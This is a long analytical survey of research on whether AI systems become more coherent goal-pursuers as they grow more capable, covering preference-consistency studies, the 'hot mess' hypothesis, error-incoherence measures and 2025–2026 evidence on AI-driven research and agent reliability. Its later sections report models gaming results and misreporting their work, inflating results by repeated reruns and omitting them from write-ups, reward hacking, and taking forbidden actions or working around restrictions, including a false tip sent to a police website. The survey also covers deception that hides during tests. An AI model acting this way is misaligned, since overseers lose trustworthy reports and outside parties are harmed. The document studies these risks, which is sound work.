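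The disagreement about scale is harder to resolve. Mazeika and colleagues included models with as few as half a billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model). These small models may have struggled with the questions. Ajayi and colleagues tested mostly stronger models. Consistency could rise steeply among weak models and then level off, or it could keep rising for familiar outcomes without extending to altered ones. Neither study's results distinguish between these possibilities.

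### One noisy ordering or several

Fitting a single utility function with noise treats every inconsistency as random error. Chawla, Thompson and Young (2026), in *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences*, propose that a model may instead draw on several orderings, each consistent in itself. Suppose a model uses three rankings equally often: A > B > C, B > C > A, and C > A > B. It will then choose A over B, B over C, and C over A two-thirds of the time each, so its combined choices form a cycle.

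Chawla and colleagues asked seven open models to compare jokes, people in car-crash dilemmas, city populations and the half-lives of isotopes. If a model's inconsistencies were only noise around one ordering, and it usually chose x over y and y over z, it should choose x over z at least as often as it made either of those choices, as in the earlier example with 73, 73 and 88 per cent. The models broke this rule more than noise could explain, even when the prompt and the order of the options stayed the same. GPT-OSS 20B chose to sacrifice a male athlete rather than a male executive, and the executive rather than an old woman, but the old woman rather than the athlete.

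The rule holds only if the noise is the same for every outcome. Mazeika and colleagues' formula lets the variance differ between outcomes, so it can accommodate some of these violations. For example, an outcome with a high but very uncertain utility may beat a poor outcome less reliably than a middling outcome with a more certain utility does. But no choice of variances can produce a preference cycle like GPT-OSS 20B's.

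A mixture of orderings often predicted the choices better than a single one. One ordering was enough to describe Gemma 4 31B's choices on the moral dilemmas, but its choices on the jokes required about three. Some orderings may reflect uncertain knowledge rather than competing values, since it took nearly five to describe OLMo 3 7B's comparisons of city populations, which have right answers.

If a model kept to one preference ordering throughout a run, each run would look like the work of a consistent agent, but two runs could pursue different things. The model's main failure would then be inconsistency between copies, which removing contradictions within each run would not correct. Chawla and colleagues did not test whether models keep to one ordering within a run.

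### Whether models use the ability they have

Tests of goal-directedness look at effort instead of rankings. Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, measured how fully models use their abilities to achieve a goal that someone gives them. If R is a model's average result, R₀ is the result of acting at random, and R* is the result it would get by making full use of its abilities, then

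goal-directedness = (R − R₀) / (R* − R₀).

A weak model that does its best scores 1, and a strong model that does no better than chance scores 0.

In one task, the model has to build the tallest possible tower from two of up to five blocks. The blocks are between 5 and 10 centimetres high. Each measurement has a typical error of 10 per cent, but the model can take any number of measurements. Two blocks picked at random make a tower of 15 centimetres on average. Suppose a model measures accurately enough, when measuring is its only job, that it could average 17 centimetres. If its towers average 16.5 centimetres, its goal-directedness is (16.5 − 15) / (17 − 15), or 0.75.

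Everitt and colleagues tested eight models in early 2025, and most fell short of full goal-directedness. Every model took fewer measurements per block when measuring was only one step in a larger task. Gemini 1.5 Pro wrote that it should probably measure each block several times, but measured each one only once before moving on. Telling a model to "really go for it" improved its results but did not make it fully goal-directed.

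Ability and goal-directedness were not closely related. GPT-4o was almost perfect at building a tower to a given design, but it did no better than the other models when it had to choose the design as well. Models that scored well on one task tended to score well on the others, which suggests that the measure captures something stable. Low scores could still reflect poor planning rather than a lack of effort, and developers may have trained some models to finish quickly, which would also lower their scores.

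In *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested whether GPT-OSS-20B could be distracted from its goal in simple mazes. When a locked door blocked the way, the model always fetched the key and reached the goal. When they removed the door but left the key, the model still picked up the key in 17 per cent of runs, but it reached the goal in 98.9 per cent of them. In these runs, 75 per cent of its wrong moves were towards the key. In a harder maze with two equally short routes, placing a useless key on one of them lowered the success rate from 75.5 to 71.4 per cent.

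Fetching keys usually helps in a maze, and the model's habit of doing so partly persists when it doesn't help, a little like the warehouse agent that keeps ordering in bulk after moving to a hospital kitchen. But the model reaches its goal 99 times out of 100, so it is clearly doing more than following that habit. Arghal and colleagues tested only one model, so their results cannot show whether such habits fade as models become more capable.

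### Stated choices, conduct and the pace of progress

Mazeika and colleagues offer some evidence that preferences carry over beyond forced choices. When they asked models open questions, such as which painting they would save from a museum fire, the largest models named the option with the highest fitted utility more than 60 per cent of the time. However, this still only tests what models say they would do.

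Zhou and Ackerman (2026), in *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, tested whether models do better work when an outcome they prefer is at stake. Utilities fitted to the choices of seven models predicted an average of 94.4 per cent of held-out choices. The researchers then gave the models writing tasks, including essays and translations, and told them that a sponsor would fund a particular outcome if their entry won a competition. AI judges compared pairs of entries without knowing which outcome each entry was written for. They favoured the entry written for the outcome the model ranked higher only 51.2 per cent of the time, indistinguishable from chance.

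The models could have written better entries, since those written after a direct instruction to make an effort won 76.8 per cent of their comparisons. The models did respond to what the sponsor would fund, as entries written for a harmful cause won only 40.5 per cent of comparisons against entries with no cause attached. A consistent ranking of outcomes was therefore almost no guide to how hard a model would work for them. *Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models* (2026) also found a gap between answers and actions in economic games, and the gap was most consistent for the model's own payoff. This matters for money pumps, which assume that an agent values money in a stable way.

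None of these experiments measures the effect of takeoff speed. A graph of consistency against capability would look the same whether developers took one year or twenty to move along it. Even a clear upward trend could not show that capability causes consistency, because more capable models tend to be newer, and developers increasingly train for consistency. Comparing models from the same generation partly avoids this problem. Across the three sizes of GPT-5.4, monotonicity did not rise steadily from smallest to largest.

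## Experiments and a survey on whether capable systems fail inconsistently

A model can rank outcomes consistently and still fail at a task in a different way each time. If a capable system were pursuing a wrong goal, its failures should be similar because they would all serve that goal, whereas the failures of a merely confused system should vary. If varied failures become more common as AI improves, coherence across runs would come late or never, and a faster takeoff would bring powerful but confused systems sooner.

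### The hot mess hypothesis

Sohl-Dickstein (2023) proposed that more intelligent agents tend to behave less coherently, or as he put it, "getting smarter makes you a hotter mess." He was responding to the fear that a superintelligent AI with a slightly wrong goal would take over the world to achieve it. He thought this fear relied on an untested assumption that the AI would pursue its goal more single-mindedly than any person or institution does.

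His doubts began with people, who seem to be the most intelligent creatures on the planet and yet have shifting, conflicting goals and often sabotage themselves. He also had doubts because of the language models of the time. Their misbehavior almost never seemed directed at some other definite goal, and a small change in the prompt or the random seed could change what they did. Finally, he argued that complex systems are harder to control than simple ones, so making everything a system does serve a single goal should get harder as the system becomes more intelligent.

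This is nearly the opposite of Omohundro's prediction that self-improving systems will find and remove their own inconsistencies. Sohl-Dickstein allowed that the trend might reverse at some level of intelligence, if entities began to examine their own behaviour and make it more coherent. He suggested watching for that point, because intelligence and coherence rising together would be a sign of the more frightening kind of misalignment. An incoherent AI would show its faults at every stage of development, whereas a coherent one with a subtly wrong goal might seem cooperative until the difference between its goal and the intended one mattered.

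### Ranking ants, companies and language models

Sohl-Dickstein tested the idea by surveying 14 acquaintances, who all had or were working towards a PhD and had done research in neuroscience, machine learning or both. Four of them listed a total of 60 AI models, non-human organisms, well-known people and human institutions. Five people then ranked all 60 by intelligence, and six others ranked them by coherence. He did not tell the participants his hypothesis.

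Within each of the survey's three categories (living creatures, organizations and AI models), the entities ranked as more intelligent were also ranked as less coherent. The three categories did not follow a single trend. AI models, for example, ranked as far less coherent than living creatures of similar intelligence. The raters largely agreed about intelligence but often disagreed about coherence, which made Sohl-Dickstein suspicious of what the coherence question had measured. He called the survey a pilot and its results suggestive.

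A ranking like this measures how coherent things seem, and simple behaviour seems coherent because it is easy to describe. In the forum discussion of *The hot mess theory of AI misalignment*, one commenter imagined an oak tree in a box with a lever that dispenses water. The tree won't pull the lever when it needs water, yet it seems more coherent than a rat because its behaviour has a simpler description. Sohl-Dickstein himself had raised a similar worry, that crows might be just as coherent as sea anemones and people might understand fewer of the crows' actions.

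The same commenter suspected that the result for organizations came from how the list was made. Suppose equal numbers of institutions are both intelligent and coherent, only intelligent, only coherent, or neither, and those with neither quality never become well known. On a list of well-known institutions, half of the intelligent ones but all of the unintelligent ones would be coherent. The list would show a negative relationship between intelligence and coherence even though the two were unrelated among institutions in general.

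The wording of the question adds another difficulty, because respondents had to judge both how well a single fixed utility function explained an entity's behaviour and how little the entity undermined itself. Someone with a job, three children and a love of acrobatics might score low on the first criterion and high on the second.

In the same discussion, Gwern objected that the conclusion would not follow even if every ranking were correct. By the survey's standard an amoeba is more coherent than a person, but people constantly kill amoebas, both deliberately and by accident, so greater coherence does not protect the weaker agent. Sohl-Dickstein had partly anticipated this objection by treating an entity's effective capability as roughly its total capability multiplied by the share it applies coherently. If capability rose from 10 to 1,000 while that share fell from 80 to 20 per cent, effective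 capability would still rise from 8 to 200. Much the same arithmetic applies to unreliable AI labour, which can drive rapid growth as long as waste does not increase too quickly.

In *Notes on the hot mess theory of AI misalignment*, Jakub found the arguments reasonable but not strong enough to support the conclusions, and that seems right. Eleven people's impressions of sloths, corporations and image classifiers are weak evidence about superintelligence. The survey was useful mainly because it turned a background assumption into something researchers could try to measure.

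### Measuring how models fail

In January 2026, Hägele and colleagues, including Sohl-Dickstein, published a test of AI models themselves. They measured error incoherence (variance divided by total error), which can rise while a model improves, as in these invented figures.

| | Total error | Squared bias | Variance | Error incoherence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smaller model | 0.40 | 0.30 | 0.10 | 25% |
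| Larger model | 0.10 | 0.04 | 0.06 | 60% |

The larger model varies less from run to run, but its repeated mistakes have declined even faster.

The main tests used Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4, OpenAI's o3-mini and o4-mini, and the open Qwen3 family. These were leading reasoning models when Hägele and colleagues did the work in the summer of 2025, but they are now several generations old. The models answered graduate-level science questions from the GPQA benchmark, general-knowledge questions from MMLU, and safety questions, such as whether they would accept being disconnected. They also tried to fix 500 real software problems from SWE-bench Verified, which uses automated tests to check each repair.

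Each model attempted each item at least 30 times. On the science and general-knowledge questions, for instance, the researchers preceded each question with one of ten sets of worked examples and collected three answers per set. The variation in answers therefore reflects changes in context as well as chance.

### Longer reasoning and larger models

Error incoherence rose with the length of a model's reasoning, or with the number of actions it took, in every task and for every leading model tested. Models usually reason for longer on harder questions, so Hägele and colleagues checked whether difficulty explained the rise. They split each model's answers to the same question into those with more reasoning than the median and those with less. Accuracy differed only slightly between the two groups, but error incoherence was much higher in the group with more reasoning.

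Instructing models to reason for longer, by contrast, improved results on the science questions and slightly lowered error incoherence for every model except Sonnet 4. Extra reasoning may do little harm in itself, and a model that spends unusually long on a question without being told to may already have gone wrong.

Hägele and colleagues suggest that noise accumulates over a long series of actions unless something corrects it. Errors that repeat in the same direction also accumulate, and in the simplest case they do so faster. Suppose each step adds random noise with a variance of 1 and a steady drift of 0.1 in one direction. After 10 steps, the variance is 10 and the squared bias is 1, so error incoherence is about 91 per cent. After 1,000 steps, the variance is 1,000 and the squared bias is 10,000, so error incoherence is about 9 per cent. The errors of an agent with a steady pull towards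 some other goal should likewise look more systematic the longer it works. The models' errors became less systematic, which is modest evidence that nothing was pulling them steadily off course in these tasks.

The results for model size were mixed. The researchers grouped general-knowledge questions by how long the largest Qwen3 model they tested (32 billion parameters) reasoned about them. As the Qwen3 models got larger, error incoherence fell on the questions that needed little reasoning and rose on those that needed the most. It also rose on the hardest questions in Google's Gemma 3 family, but not in Meta's Llama 3 family. Reasoning length predicted error incoherence better than model size did.

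### Models that imitate an optimizer

A language model's goals are hard to observe, so Hägele and colleagues also trained small models on a task with a known goal. The task is to find the bottom of a smooth four-dimensional valley that curves 50 times more steeply in one direction than in another. An ordinary program walks downhill in steps of fixed length, and the researchers recorded 20,000 of its walks, each 4,096 steps long. They then trained transformers, the type of neural network behind language models, to read a position written in digits and predict the program's next step. The networks had from about 47,000 to 5 million parameters.

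In the test, each network started from 4,096 points and took 2,048 steps, each beginning where the last one ended. A small mistake could therefore lead it to a position where it made a worse one. Larger networks followed the program's path for longer before straying. Bias fell much faster with size than variance did, so variance made up a larger share of the larger networks' remaining error. Hägele and colleagues concluded that the networks learn the right objective faster than they learn to pursue it reliably over many steps.

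If general AI learned in that order, a powerful system would learn what its developers wanted before it could pursue any goal steadily, which would favour late coherence. But the smaller networks were not pursuing a different objective. They stopped short of the bottom because they could no longer work out the next step, and the calculation counts this as bias. The networks always chose their most probable output, so the scatter came from different starting points, not from repeated runs of the same problem. They were also trained only to copy individual steps. Rewarding them for reaching the bottom would have reinforced course corrections, and developers now train language models heavily on results.

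The experiment accompanied a more general argument about dynamical systems, which are systems whose state changes step by step according to a rule. A language model generating text is one example, because each new word depends on the words so far. Hägele and colleagues point out that optimizers of a fixed objective have measure zero among all dynamical systems, meaning that a system drawn at random would have no chance of being one, just as a number drawn at random between 0 and 1 has no chance of being exactly 0.5. They infer that making an AI act as an optimizer will take considerable effort, and that this will get harder as models become more capable.

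### Averaging several attempts

When a system can try a task repeatedly and its attempts vary independently, averaging E attempts divides the variance by E and leaves the bias unchanged. For the larger model in the table, averaging six attempts would cut the variance from 0.06 to 0.01 while the squared bias stayed at 0.04, so error incoherence would fall from 60 to 20 per cent. Hägele and colleagues confirmed the pattern by collecting 320 answers from o4-mini to each science question and averaging up to 32 at a time.

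They note that this is impractical for most actions in the world, because an agent cannot undo and repeat them. An AI laboratory is a partial exception, since repeated runs and tests can catch scattered mistakes.

Combining attempts reduces random variation even when they share a tendency towards something harmful. If each copy of a model independently favoured a harmful plan 60 per cent of the time, a majority vote of 101 copies would choose it about 98 per cent of the time.

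### The dispute over the measure

A critique posted in February 2026, *Anthropic’s “Hot Mess” paper overstates its case*, objected mainly to the word "incoherence". In ordinary English, an incoherent agent is one that cannot stick to a purpose. The study's ratio measures only the share of an agent's error that comes from variance, regardless of how rarely the agent errs. In the critique's example, a model has a variance of 0.001 and a bias of 0.000001. It counts as extremely incoherent because nearly all of its error is variance, even though it almost never fails.

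The critique also says the paper emphasized its results selectively. The abstract correctly stated that larger models were more incoherent "in several settings", but in most comparisons, error incoherence stayed the same or fell as models got larger. For Gemma 3, it fell on four of the five groups of general-knowledge questions and rose slightly on the hardest. The critique accepts that the study could have honestly reported an effect of task length. Its strongest complaints are about the accompanying blog post, which drew firmer conclusions about superintelligence than the experiments could support.

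The critique answers the argument that optimizers are rare by quoting Anthropic's own Claude Opus 4.5. Systems that write grammatical English or do arithmetic also have measure zero among dynamical systems, yet language models do both because training does not pick systems at random. Developers are also working hard to build AI that can solve difficult problems over long periods.

One of the study's authors agreed in the comments that the term had caused confusion and suggested "cross-sample error-consistency" as more precise. Sohl-Dickstein then apologized for the blog post, which the team had written much more hastily than the paper. The team revised the post to say throughout that the measure concerns only the share of variance in errors. The paper now uses the term "error-incoherence" as well.

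Sohl-Dickstein defended the research itself, arguing that two of the three settings in which the paper compares intelligence with error incoherence show a clear positive relationship. However, those two are the 2023 survey and the artificial valley, and the third, the only one to measure real language models, gave the mixed result. He also said that the model with a variance of 0.001 would be much better to have, since any unintended goal it pursued would differ across copies and over time. He accepted that every interesting property is rare among dynamical systems, but said this was his point, because developers have to work to achieve each one.

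His best reply is that developers try hard to reduce a model's total error but put no particular effort into whether the remaining errors are systematic or scattered. So agents becoming more reliable is no evidence about what their remaining failures will look like. This is a fair defence of the question, but in making it he also concedes much of the critique. If a system rarely made mistakes and made them unpredictably, it could hold a goal for months and still have an error incoherence close to 1.

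### Whether larger models vary more

Later in 2026, Graham, Barsheshat and colleagues (2026), in *An Investigation of Model Coherence*, went back to the raw data and found that the measure itself could have produced the rise with size. In the comparisons by size, each answer is a single letter. Let g be the share of a model's answers to a question that are right and m the share that match its most common answer. For these data,

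error incoherence ≈ (1 − m) / (1 − g).

If the model's most common answer is right, m equals g, so the ratio is 1 no matter how rarely the model errs. A model that is right eight times out of nine therefore scores 1, the maximum, while a model that gives the same wrong answer eight times and the right answer once scores 0.125.

The effect carries over to whole sets of questions. Suppose a small model answers two questions ten times each. It answers the first correctly eight times. On the second, it gives the same wrong answer eight times and a different wrong answer twice. It has departed from its usual answers four times and been wrong 12 times, so its error incoherence is 4/12, or about 33 per cent. A larger model that answers both questions correctly nine times out of ten departs from its usual answers only twice, but those are its only errors, so its error incoherence is 100 per cent.

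The coding results have a similar property. If a model passes a software test with probability p, its error is 1 − p, its squared bias is (1 − p)² and its variance is p(1 − p). Error incoherence, which is variance divided by error, therefore equals the pass rate p on any single test.

Graham and colleagues then applied four other measures to the same answers, such as how often two attempts at a question disagree and how often a model misses a question it usually gets right. On the hardest fifth of the general-knowledge questions, all four were lower for the largest model than for the smallest in each of the three families. The result was the same for the science questions. Larger models varied less in these data, and the claim that they fail more like a hot mess depends on which ratio is used.

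This objection does not easily explain the effect of long reasoning. Accuracy fell as reasoning grew longer, so the ratio should have fallen too if accuracy were driving it. The comparison within single questions also held accuracy nearly constant. The finding about length is therefore better supported than the one about size.

Graham and colleagues also tested newer models. They wrote 175 short, clear questions with either high stakes or an obvious good answer, so that a sensible agent would have little excuse for contradicting itself. One question was whether it is all right to keep the cash from a lost wallet and post the wallet back. They put each question 20 times to 16 models from OpenAI and Anthropic, including Claude Opus 5 and Claude Fable 5, and another model sorted the answers into incompatible positions. On average, a model's answers to a question amounted to the equivalent of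 1.06 positions. Part of the inconsistency in other studies may come from unclear questions or from choices that a model has no reason to care about. Graham and colleagues point out that a good score on their test does not prove that a model is coherent.

Agents doing longer tasks look less consistent. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) tested 15 models released between early 2024 and mid-2026 on customer-service and general research tasks, running each task five times per model. Even the latest models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, often solved a task on one attempt and failed it on another. They tended to choose the same kinds of action each time but in a different order. Smaller models were frequently at least as consistent as larger ones, perhaps because a larger model knows more ways to approach a task.

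That comparison also depends on the scoring formula. Rabanser and colleagues score consistency on each task as (2p − 1)², where p is the share of attempts that succeed. A small model that fails all five attempts scores 1, and a larger one that succeeds three times out of five scores 0.04. A model's consistency score can therefore fall simply because it has begun to solve tasks it used to fail every time. The study is better evidence that capable agents remain inconsistent than that capability makes them inconsistent.

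### Competent pursuit of a wrong goal

This research is motivated by the danger of a system that competently pursues a wrong goal. Sohl-Dickstein argued that deception in pursuit of such a goal would count as bias, because the system would consistently produce the same unwanted result. That is true only if the result occurs during the test. A deceptive system that behaved well while researchers were watching would make few errors, and those might be ordinary mistakes that varied at random.

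A system can also score as incoherent while trying to do the same thing in every run. For example, if an accounting agent tries to steal money every time it runs and a bank's security stops 90 of every 100 attempts, money goes missing in 10 per cent of runs. Measured by whether money goes missing, the agent's error is 0.1, its squared bias 0.01 and its variance 0.09, so its error incoherence is 90 per cent. That variance comes from the bank's security.

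Models that researchers have deliberately misaligned offer a little evidence about whether wrong goals are stable. Graham and colleagues tested several that other groups had made by training an ordinary model on a narrow set of bad examples. One, trained to write insecure code, gave five incompatible descriptions of itself when they asked it 20 times who it was. When they asked about unintended goals, it wrote in one answer that it always sought power and in another that it wanted to make the world a better place. It averaged about 2.4 positions per question. The narrow training may have caused the inconsistency, since mixing in ordinary examples restored consistency in two models trained on politically slanted economics. Such models are poor stand-ins for a competent system with a wrong goal, so their inconsistency is weak evidence that such a system could not exist.

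Hägele and colleagues limit their conclusion to goals that nobody trained for. They write that coherent pursuit of badly chosen goals that developers did train for "remains a problem", and that their results make research on it relatively more important. Their tasks had right answers and, they believe, no serious mismatch between what training rewarded and what developers wanted. Where there is a mismatch, they expect variance and imperfect learning to shrink as models improve, while the error from the wrong objective stays. If that error contributes 0.02 throughout and variance falls from 0.08 to 0.002, error incoherence drops from 80 to about 9 per cent. The model would make far fewer mistakes, and most of those left would come from reliably doing what its training had rewarded.

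## What AI systems in use in 2025 and 2026 show

AI progress sped up in 2025 and 2026, while AI agents showed little sign of lasting goals of their own. This is only a partial separation of speed from coherence, because agents also became better at keeping to an assigned goal through a long task, which is one kind of coherence. The evidence on speed is much better than the evidence on coherence, although some measurements of speed depend on how researchers treat agents that cheat.

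### Automation inside AI companies

AI companies now use AI for much of their own research. According to Anthropic figures collected by Chan and colleagues, AI wrote a low single-digit percentage of the company's approved code in January 2025 and over 80 per cent in May 2026. The share of research and development work that AI completed with only high-level human supervision rose from 1 per cent in March 2026 to 26 per cent in August.

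The supervision figure is better evidence of coherence than the share of code that AI writes. A researcher who dictates every function to a model and corrects each one adds to that share, even if the model could not have kept the project on track by itself for an hour. An agent with only high-level supervision has to direct more of the work itself. But Anthropic decides what counts as high-level, and outsiders cannot easily check.

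OpenAI's *Research acceleration* reports that between March and October 2026, its agents' estimated success rate rose from 23 to 46 per cent on research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and from 13 to 35 per cent on those that would take four to eight. Agents succeeded at 79 per cent of tasks that involved monitoring training runs, 35 per cent of those that involved launching them, and 25 per cent of those that involved writing code for the systems that run finished models. Monitoring requires an agent to stay with one job, so a lack of persistence is probably not the main reason they fail at the other tasks.

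METR spent 11 weeks investigating whether this automation had sped up Anthropic's progress. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports the result, published in November 2026. Since October 2025, the benchmark scores of Anthropic's models have risen at 1.9 times the earlier rate, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR ruled out faster growth in training compute as the cause. Its best guess, according to Rodriguez in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?*, is that AI helping with the research accounts for about 80 per cent of the speed-up. If so, progress without that help would be running at about 1.2 times the old rate. Anthropic redacted most of the reasoning behind the 80 per cent figure, so readers have to rely on METR's judgement.

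In informal polls and interviews, employees with access to Anthropic's most capable internal model said it made them about 12 times as productive on average. If they were even roughly right, most of the extra work has not yet led to better models. Some of it may have gone to waste, and some may be waiting for computing power or for training runs to finish.

Chan and colleagues judged in September that the productivity gains had not reached the threshold for an intelligence explosion, though newer systems were probably approaching it. To cross it, AI would have to keep progress accelerating even if companies added no more people or computing power, and whether it can depends on the returns to research effort. METR's findings came two months later. The blogger thezvi, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, quotes Ajeya Cotra of METR as thinking that Anthropic has already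 crossed its own threshold for "dramatic acceleration". That threshold, two years of progress in one, is easier to reach because a company could meet it by doubling its pace once, without accelerating further. People also still direct the research at Anthropic. The evidence so far therefore comes from the period before a possible fast takeoff, and coherence could still change during the takeoff.

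### How long a task models can complete

METR's time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long a human expert takes, at which METR predicts an agent will succeed half the time. It indicates how difficult a task the agent can do, not how long the agent can work unattended, since agents usually finish several times faster than people. But METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that a long task has to be a single piece of work, so a thousand one-hour mathematics problems don't count as a thousand-hour task. A typical long task is debugging a complex system, where each fix reveals a new problem that makes sense only to someone who remembers what they have already tried. A rising time horizon is therefore some evidence of growing coherence within a task, as well as of growing skill.

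*Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) gives METR's estimates of the length of tasks that five models could do. GPT-3.5 could do tasks of about 30 seconds, and GPT-4, released in March 2023, could do tasks of 4 minutes. The estimate rose to 40 minutes for o1 in December 2024, 3 hours for GPT-5 in August 2025 and 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026. Between GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.6, it doubled twice in six months, which matches the doubling time of about three months that Chan and colleagues give for the period since 2024. Before that, the doubling time was about seven months.

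The recent figures are very uncertain because the best models can now do some of METR's hardest tasks. The confidence interval for Opus 4.6 runs from 5 to 66 hours. The last doubling time was about eight months if the true figure was 5 hours, and about six weeks if it was 66 hours.

Cheating makes the measurement harder still. METR detected more of it in OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol than in any public model it had tested before. *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol sets a coding record* (Buntz, 2026) reports three estimates of the model's time horizon. METR usually counts runs with cheating as failures, which gives 11.3 hours. Leaving those runs out gives 71 hours, with a confidence interval from 13 to 11,400 hours. Counting them as successes gives more than 270 hours. METR considers none of these figures robust.

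The difference between 11.3 and 270 hours is about 4.6 doublings, or 14 months of progress at the recent pace. A judgement about what the model was trying to do can therefore change its measured capability more than a year of progress does. The strict rule understates an agent's ability if it cheats on a task it could do honestly, while the lenient rule overstates its ability if it cheats because it can't do the task.

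METR has since added longer and more open-ended tasks, and Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues published the results in November in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (2026). *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026) reports that some abilities are still growing exponentially, but that models remain weaker at tasks that need judgement than at coding. When METR had models design new tests of AI, its staff found none of the designs useful. Models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

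An agent with poor judgement can still be coherent, since it can pursue a badly chosen project with great persistence. But poor judgement and incoherence may have a common cause. Developers train agents by reinforcement learning mostly on tasks with checkable results, so agents have had less practice at sticking to a goal whose success is slow or hard to confirm.

Models also do less well in ordinary work than on benchmarks. In October 2026, OpenAI's agents succeeded at just under half of research tasks lasting two to four hours, although METR had estimated eight months earlier that Opus 4.6 could complete 12-hour tasks about half the time. METR warns that its tasks are cleaner than most jobs. Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, argues from internal data at OpenAI and Google that benchmark trends greatly overstate what AI can do in real research. Naam also notes that the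 length of task OpenAI's agents complete 80 per cent of the time grew much more slowly from June to October than forecasts had implied. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tested six leading models on tasks from the research group Epoch AI, and none met the standard the group would expect of an employee. These results lower estimates of how capable agents are now, but they are weaker evidence that progress is slow, because OpenAI's success rates at least doubled in seven months.

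### A research project from start to finish

Epoch AI has also tested whether models can take a research project from the first idea to a working result. In *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026), it gave GPT-5.6 Sol and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 3,000 hours of AI chip time each. Each had to invent a new way of improving a language model after its main training. The researchers compared the results with a method from a recent paper that neither model had seen. In that method, a model teaches itself from its earlier mistakes.

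Sol's method achieved 35 per cent of the human method's gain on a generous reading. But it slowed training, and the figure fell to 15 per cent when the researchers compared the methods at similar training times. Even that gain seems to have come from copying older techniques. Fable 5's method did not improve performance, contrary to the model's claim.

Both models made their results look better by repeating almost identical training runs. If ten such runs differ only by chance, with a standard deviation of one point, the best will on average beat the mean by about 1.5 points, even if the new method has no effect. The transcripts show that both models recognized this. Fable 5 described its reruns as "purely to fish for better checkpoints" (saved versions of the model). In their write-ups, Fable 5 mentioned its reruns only in passing and Sol omitted its reruns entirely.

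Owen and Bye leave open whether this was deliberate cheating, confusion or incoherent behaviour. Confusion alone is a poor explanation, because it should sometimes make the results look worse than they are. These errors all made the results look better, and two models from rival companies made the same ones. They look more like a shared bias than the inconsistent errors that Hägele and colleagues found on long tasks. But the bias was only towards a good score on one project, so it does not show that either model would pursue any goal after the project ended.

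Newer models that had probably seen the human method in training also failed to match it. GPT-6 Astra came closest. It searched the code for the method's name and partly rebuilt the method, but did not mention this in its account. Claude Fable 5.1 began to implement the method and gave up after several disappointing experiments. It may have lacked persistence or been unable to tell a faulty implementation from a bad idea. Either weakness would waste AI labour in a takeoff. But Owen and Bye note that recent models do far better on this test than models from a year earlier would have.

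### What cheating rates can show

Gray Swan, an AI security company, launched a public tracker of AI risks in December 2026. One of its tests measures reward hacking, in which an agent exploits a flaw in how a task is scored instead of doing the task. iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models* reports that the rate of reward hacking across 25 scenarios was 0.8 per cent for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, 4.1 per cent for Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Opus 5.5, 50.9 per cent for xAI's Grok 4.7 and 62.8 per cent for Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash.

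Even the lowest rate matters when agents are used heavily. TechRadar's *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems* quotes Gray Swan's warning that agents meet opportunities to cheat many times a day. An agent that cheats 0.8 per cent of the time has a 55 per cent chance of cheating at least once in 100 independent opportunities.

A model's average cheating rate does not show whether it cheats by chance, from habit or in pursuit of a goal. A model that cheats in 64 per cent of runs might cheat every time in 16 of 25 scenarios and never in the other nine, which would make its behaviour perfectly repeatable. But if it cheats in 64 per cent of the runs of every scenario, nobody could predict any single run with much confidence.

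METR's data on task success suggest that real models fall in between. GPT-5 succeeded every time on about a third of the tasks close to its time horizon, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. If cheating follows a similar pattern, it depends much more on the situation than on chance. Chance cannot explain the difference between 0.8 and 62.8 per cent.

Gray Swan thinks that training often gives models a habit of cheating, because rewarding them for passing a check teaches them to pass it by any means. An earlier test fits this description. *Quickly assessing reward hacking-like behavior in LLMs* ran OpenAI and Anthropic models through four scenarios in 2025 and found that small changes to the prompt had a large effect on how much they cheated. A settled desire for high scores should not vary with the wording. The finding is weaker evidence of a habit if the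 new wording changes what the model expects to get away with, because an agent that wanted high scores would respond to that too.

Other evidence suggests something more deliberate than habit. The UK's AI Security Institute counts a model as cheating in its cybersecurity tests if it goes outside the permitted scope or takes a forbidden action. The institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* treats its cheating rates as lower bounds because the automated monitor that reads each run can miss cases. The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat* describes GPT-5.6 Sol raising concerns about forbidden actions and then taking them anyway. Claude Mythos Preview also recognized the rules but made exceptions for itself. Both models knew the rules and put the result first, but it was the result they had been assigned, so these cases are evidence of strong pursuit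 of an assigned goal, not of a lasting one.

Low cheating rates are also hard to interpret. thezvi's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* quotes OpenAI's safety report, which found that GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs than GPT-6 Astra of recognizing when it was in a test, and was more likely to leave out known obstacles when it reported on its work. So although GPT-6.2 Astra cheated least in Gray Swan's scenarios, it is not reliably candid elsewhere. This fits Lindsey's account, in which alignment training often changes behaviour only in narrow contexts. The model's low rate may reflect a real reluctance to cheat, an ability to spot tests, or both.

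None of these tests shows how coherence has changed over time. METR's time horizons cover models from 2019 onwards, but Gray Swan's tracker is new, and the other tests use different scenarios and definitions of cheating, so a rate from 2025 cannot be compared with one from 2026. Even a single test repeated for years would measure only how well models stick to assigned tasks, and a model could improve at that without becoming more coherent in any other way.

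### Unintended actions on real websites

In October 2026, Anthropic published *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use*, a report on cases outside such scenarios. Claude took unintended actions on real websites, including some run by US government agencies. In most cases, it worked around a restriction when it should have stopped. In July, for example, Claude Haiku 4.5 sent a false tip to a Philadelphia police website about unsolved murders. Anthropic called the overall impact minimal but suspended live internet access for all its internal evaluations.

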